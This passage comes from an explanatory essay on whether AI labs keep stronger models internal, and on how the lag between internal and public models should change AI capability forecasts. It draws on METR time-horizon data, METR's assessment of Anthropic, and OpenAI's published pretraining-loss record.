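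Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both new models to comply with a US government directive. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disputed the directive. That month, President Trump also signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which labs would show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before a wider release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model affected. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for about a month when it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited launch, and objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the norm. After further testing, officials cleared the model for release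 on 9 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. A company that wanted to keep its best model for training would have had little reason to complain about a limited launch.

### Models that labs do not plan to sell

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provides better evidence for Gwern's argument. In it, the company disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release.

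Anthropic confirms that Model 2 is better than anything it sells, that it uses the model to generate data, and that it plans to keep it internal. But Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6, and "data generation" could include test material as well as training data for a successor. Anthropic also used Mythos 5 to generate data while partners had access to it, so the need for data cannot by itself explain why Anthropic kept Model 2 private.

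Anthropic has also published results from internal research models without saying whether or when it will release the models. On 10 August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026). In September, an internal model, possibly the same one, made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times faster on average, according to *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026) that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from an unreleased research version of Claude.

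Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorised in 2026 that Anthropic had finished training a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* treats this as online rumour. The disclosure of Model 2 makes the theory more believable, but Anthropic has not said that Model 2 is the model Patel meant or that it is training a successor. Patel also co-wrote the 3.5 Opus story, and Gwern's comment quotes him on an Anthropic reasoning model that was allegedly better than o3. All three stories lead back to Patel, so they are not independent evidence of a pattern.

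凤凰网 relays a November Axios story in which more than 20 people familiar with internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic considered the labs' newest models too dangerous to release. If they are right, the labs have a strong safety reason to withhold those models, unrelated to training data.

Labs withhold models that are better than their public ones, usually for weeks or months and sometimes with no plan to release them. No lab has given Gwern's reason for a delay, although a lab with that reason might prefer to cite safety. Running costs, which are part of his argument, probably mattered for 3.5 Opus and Mythos Preview. The value of training data helps explain why a lab would build and use a model it never intends to sell, such as Model 2, but it explains much less about the delays to o3, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, which had more ordinary causes.

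## Using the argument in forecasting

A forecaster who looks only at public models misses what the labs are still holding back, usually a few months of work. Many people who shared Gwern's comment in January 2025 drew a much bigger conclusion from it, that OpenAI was close to superintelligence.

### How the comment spread

According to Ruthenis's timeline, anonymous Twitter accounts that hinted at ties to OpenAI were already excited about something inside the company when Gwern offered his explanation for the mood there. The accounts then claimed that a newly trained model had surprised and scared OpenAI's researchers, and Gwern's comment went viral. When the press reported on GPT-4b micro, a real OpenAI model for biotechnology, the accounts credited their own supposed model with a discovery in "health and longevity". They eventually promised superintelligence within weeks and described an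 "o4-alpha" that they said OpenAI would not release until 2026. Brown and Altman each complained about the hype, and the accounts went quieter.

The o4-alpha story is more or less the withholding claim presented as a leak. A reader who saw it in the same week as Gwern's comment could easily have counted the two as separate evidence, although the accounts offered no proof and Gwern had described no such model.

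Ruthenis could find no OpenAI employee who had joined in under a real name, apart from Brown, who was trying to calm people down. His advice to discard the supposed leaks and keep the rest of Gwern's argument was sound, because the case for training on transcripts doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI is excited. He was less careful with his own theory. He leaned slightly towards thinking that OpenAI had orchestrated the episode, because of its timing and an Axios story that he believed the company had helped to shape.

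Gwern later listed the people he had in mind. The list leaves out those accounts and the Axios story that described OpenAI staff as "jazzed" and "spooked", but it only partly answers Ruthenis's objection. Two of the people on it, Brundage and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had left the company in 2024, and another entry was itself an anonymous account. Some of Gwern's evidence also came from private conversations that readers could not check.

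### Romero's hidden GPT-5

Romero's essay in The Algorithmic Bridge reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. He combined the SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus with an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of the number rumoured for GPT-4. Romero reasoned that if a much smaller model did better than its predecessor, it had probably learned from a larger one. He concluded that OpenAI must have its own equivalent of 3.5 Opus and proposed that this was GPT-5.

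He also suggested that OpenAI might keep a very strong model private to put off an awkward decision about whether to declare it AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI.

The weak step is identifying the teacher model. GPT-4 was much larger than GPT-4o and could have done some of the teaching, and even an unreleased teacher might not have been a model that OpenAI would call GPT-5. OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The only teacher of GPT-5 that OpenAI has named is o3, which was on sale to the public. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, o3 scores about 147 and GPT-5 scores 150, a modest gain for a model that was supposedly too valuable to release.

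OpenAI published a record of its base models in November 2026 that provides further evidence. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found that the record showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have left a model out, but the record shows no sign of a giant teacher model far ahead of what the public had in January 2025.

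### The rule and its arithmetic

A forecaster who believes that labs have hidden models needs to estimate how far ahead those models are. The best internal model is as capable as the best public model will be one release lag from now. If the lag is L months and some measure of capability doubles every D months, internal models are ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D) on that measure.

If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lag makes internal models about 1.4 times as capable as released ones, and a six-month lag makes them twice as capable.

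A more current version can use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that it completes in about half of attempts. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about its 2026 revision, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 over a three-month lag and 3.3 over a six-month lag. The 15 weeks between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would correspond to a factor of about two.

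These figures are less reliable than they look, because the faster rate comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on public models, warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model with twice the time horizon is also not twice as good at everything.

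A constant lag shifts dates but doesn't change the rate of progress. If the public trend reaches some threshold in December 2027 and the lag is four months, the labs reach it internally in August. But a forecast about public models needs no correction, since the release dates behind the trend already include the lag. Moving a forecast of next year's public benchmark scores forward by four months because labs have better private models would count the lag twice.

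If the lag changes, outsiders who rely on public models will also misjudge the rate of progress. If it grows from two months to six over a year, the newest public model matches what the lab had two months earlier at the start of the year and six months earlier at the end, so outsiders see only eight months of progress in twelve. With a true doubling time of six months, internal capability grows fourfold while public capability grows about 2.5 times, as if the doubling time were nine months. If the lag instead fell from six months to two, outsiders would see 16 months of progress in a year and might wrongly conclude that progress had accelerated.

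The rule can also overstate the gap. Labs keep improving a model before they release it, so the public version includes some improvements that did not exist when the lag began. The rule also cannot be applied to a model with no planned release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### Estimates of the gap

The gap between internal and public models varies a lot between tasks, so the single rough figure many people have in mind can't describe it well. In a LessWrong discussion from around the time of GPT-5, one user assumed that internal models were about six months ahead but doubted the estimate, asking why OpenAI's developers would then have any use for Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic sells to everyone. Another user replied that internal models were not six months ahead in general. They might lead by several months on particular benchmarks, as OpenAI's olympiad model did in mathematics,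 and still be too unpolished for daily work, while Anthropic was probably a few months ahead of OpenAI in coding. That would explain why OpenAI's developers could still find Claude Code useful.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred from OpenAI's announcement about the olympiad model that GPT-5 might be well behind the company's internal models. This is about as well supported as such inferences get, because it rests on a public statement by the lab about a specific ability.

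*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, treats internal and public models separately. Its fictional leading lab keeps a model called Agent-2 to itself in January 2027 and uses it for AI research. By March the lab has Agent-3, and in July it sells the public a cheaper and weaker version. The delay is only about four months, but it matters a great deal in the story because the private models speed up the lab's own work.

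METR has since looked for that effect at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company, including its data on unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that this put events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

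METR's chart of Anthropic's models also allows a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models. The LessWrong user dprkay noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two internal models shared dates with public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay guessed from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model. One of the two internal models is labeled Model 2. If it is the Model 2 that Anthropic disclosed in August, which staff found noticeably better than anything on sale, it was only a few weeks ahead on this index.

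Anthropic's faster progress also shows up in public data. After METR's assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that Anthropic's released models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch's ordinary index in late 2025. OpenAI's models had shown a similar speedup in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same effect arriving later, rather than the result of AI helping with research. Whatever the cause, outsiders could see the change without access to internal models, as one would expect from the arithmetic if the lag had stayed about the same.

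The forecaster Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a strong shift towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon because of METR's assessment. He was moved by evidence that AI was speeding up research more, and improving faster, than he had expected, rather than by any estimate of how far private models were ahead of public ones.

The rate of progress usually matters more to a forecast than how far public models lag behind internal ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR recalls starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but within a month the forecaster's predictions looked much too conservative. With a seven-month doubling time, five hours becomes about 16 hours after a year, or 22 if internal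 models are three months ahead. With a 3.5-month doubling time, it becomes about 54 hours, even without counting any internal lead.

### Forecasts that can fail

Forecasters can excuse any failed prediction about what AI will be able to do by a given date by claiming that a hidden model can do it. Suppose someone predicts that by December AI will do a month of programming unaided, and in December no public model can. The forecaster can reply that a private one does, and nobody outside the labs can refute this at the time.

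Optimism among staff is poor evidence that a lab has a stronger model it hasn't released. Employees know things outsiders don't, but they often own shares in the company, and a cheerful post could follow a breakthrough or just a good week. In the year after the excitement of January 2025, OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 and reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. That progress was fast, but it fell well short of the superintelligence that the anonymous accounts had promised within weeks.

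A forecaster can avoid the excuse by specifying in advance the size of the gap and a date for checking it. Someone who predicted in early March 2026 that a lab was already using a model well ahead of anything on sale could have checked the prediction by 7 April against the internal-use date in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Outside inspectors can provide another check. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

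Both kinds of check have gaps. System cards mostly cover models that a lab has decided to release or announce, so an average of the published lags leaves out models the lab never mentions. Inspectors need the lab's permission to publish. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

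### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which let outsiders directly compare an internal model with the rest of the series. OpenAI measures the loss on text from its own codebase that it held out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use the measure to agree on common safety limits, and acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

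*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With loss in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. The chart also includes an unnamed internal model, which METR left out of the fit. Mowshowitz describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and this internal model.

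At least one internal model was ahead of the public frontier in November 2026, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on tweets. Converting such a gap into months is harder. If an internal model's loss were 0.013 lower than the best public model's, that would be one month of progress at the recent rate of improvement, but seven months at the earlier rate. A forecaster estimating a lab's lead therefore has to decide which rate will continue.

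In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thought the sudden change in speed was less surprising than METR's chart made it look. gw pointed out that it was already widely understood that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and then used computing power it already had. An attentive outsider could have guessed the direction of the change from public remarks, but not its size.

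Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the part of training that Gwern was writing about. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In January 2025, before o3 was on sale, forecasters could have learned almost nothing from loss about how far ahead it was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point about reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

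A large change in loss can also occur without a matching change in measured ability. OpenAI's loss record breaks sharply from its old trend in 2026, but two capability indices, Epoch's and one of METR's own, do not. In a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A better base model may therefore gain less from long reasoning than an older one did. If so, a lab could have an internal model that is far ahead in pretraining but whose advantage shrinks once it and the model it is compared with reason at length.
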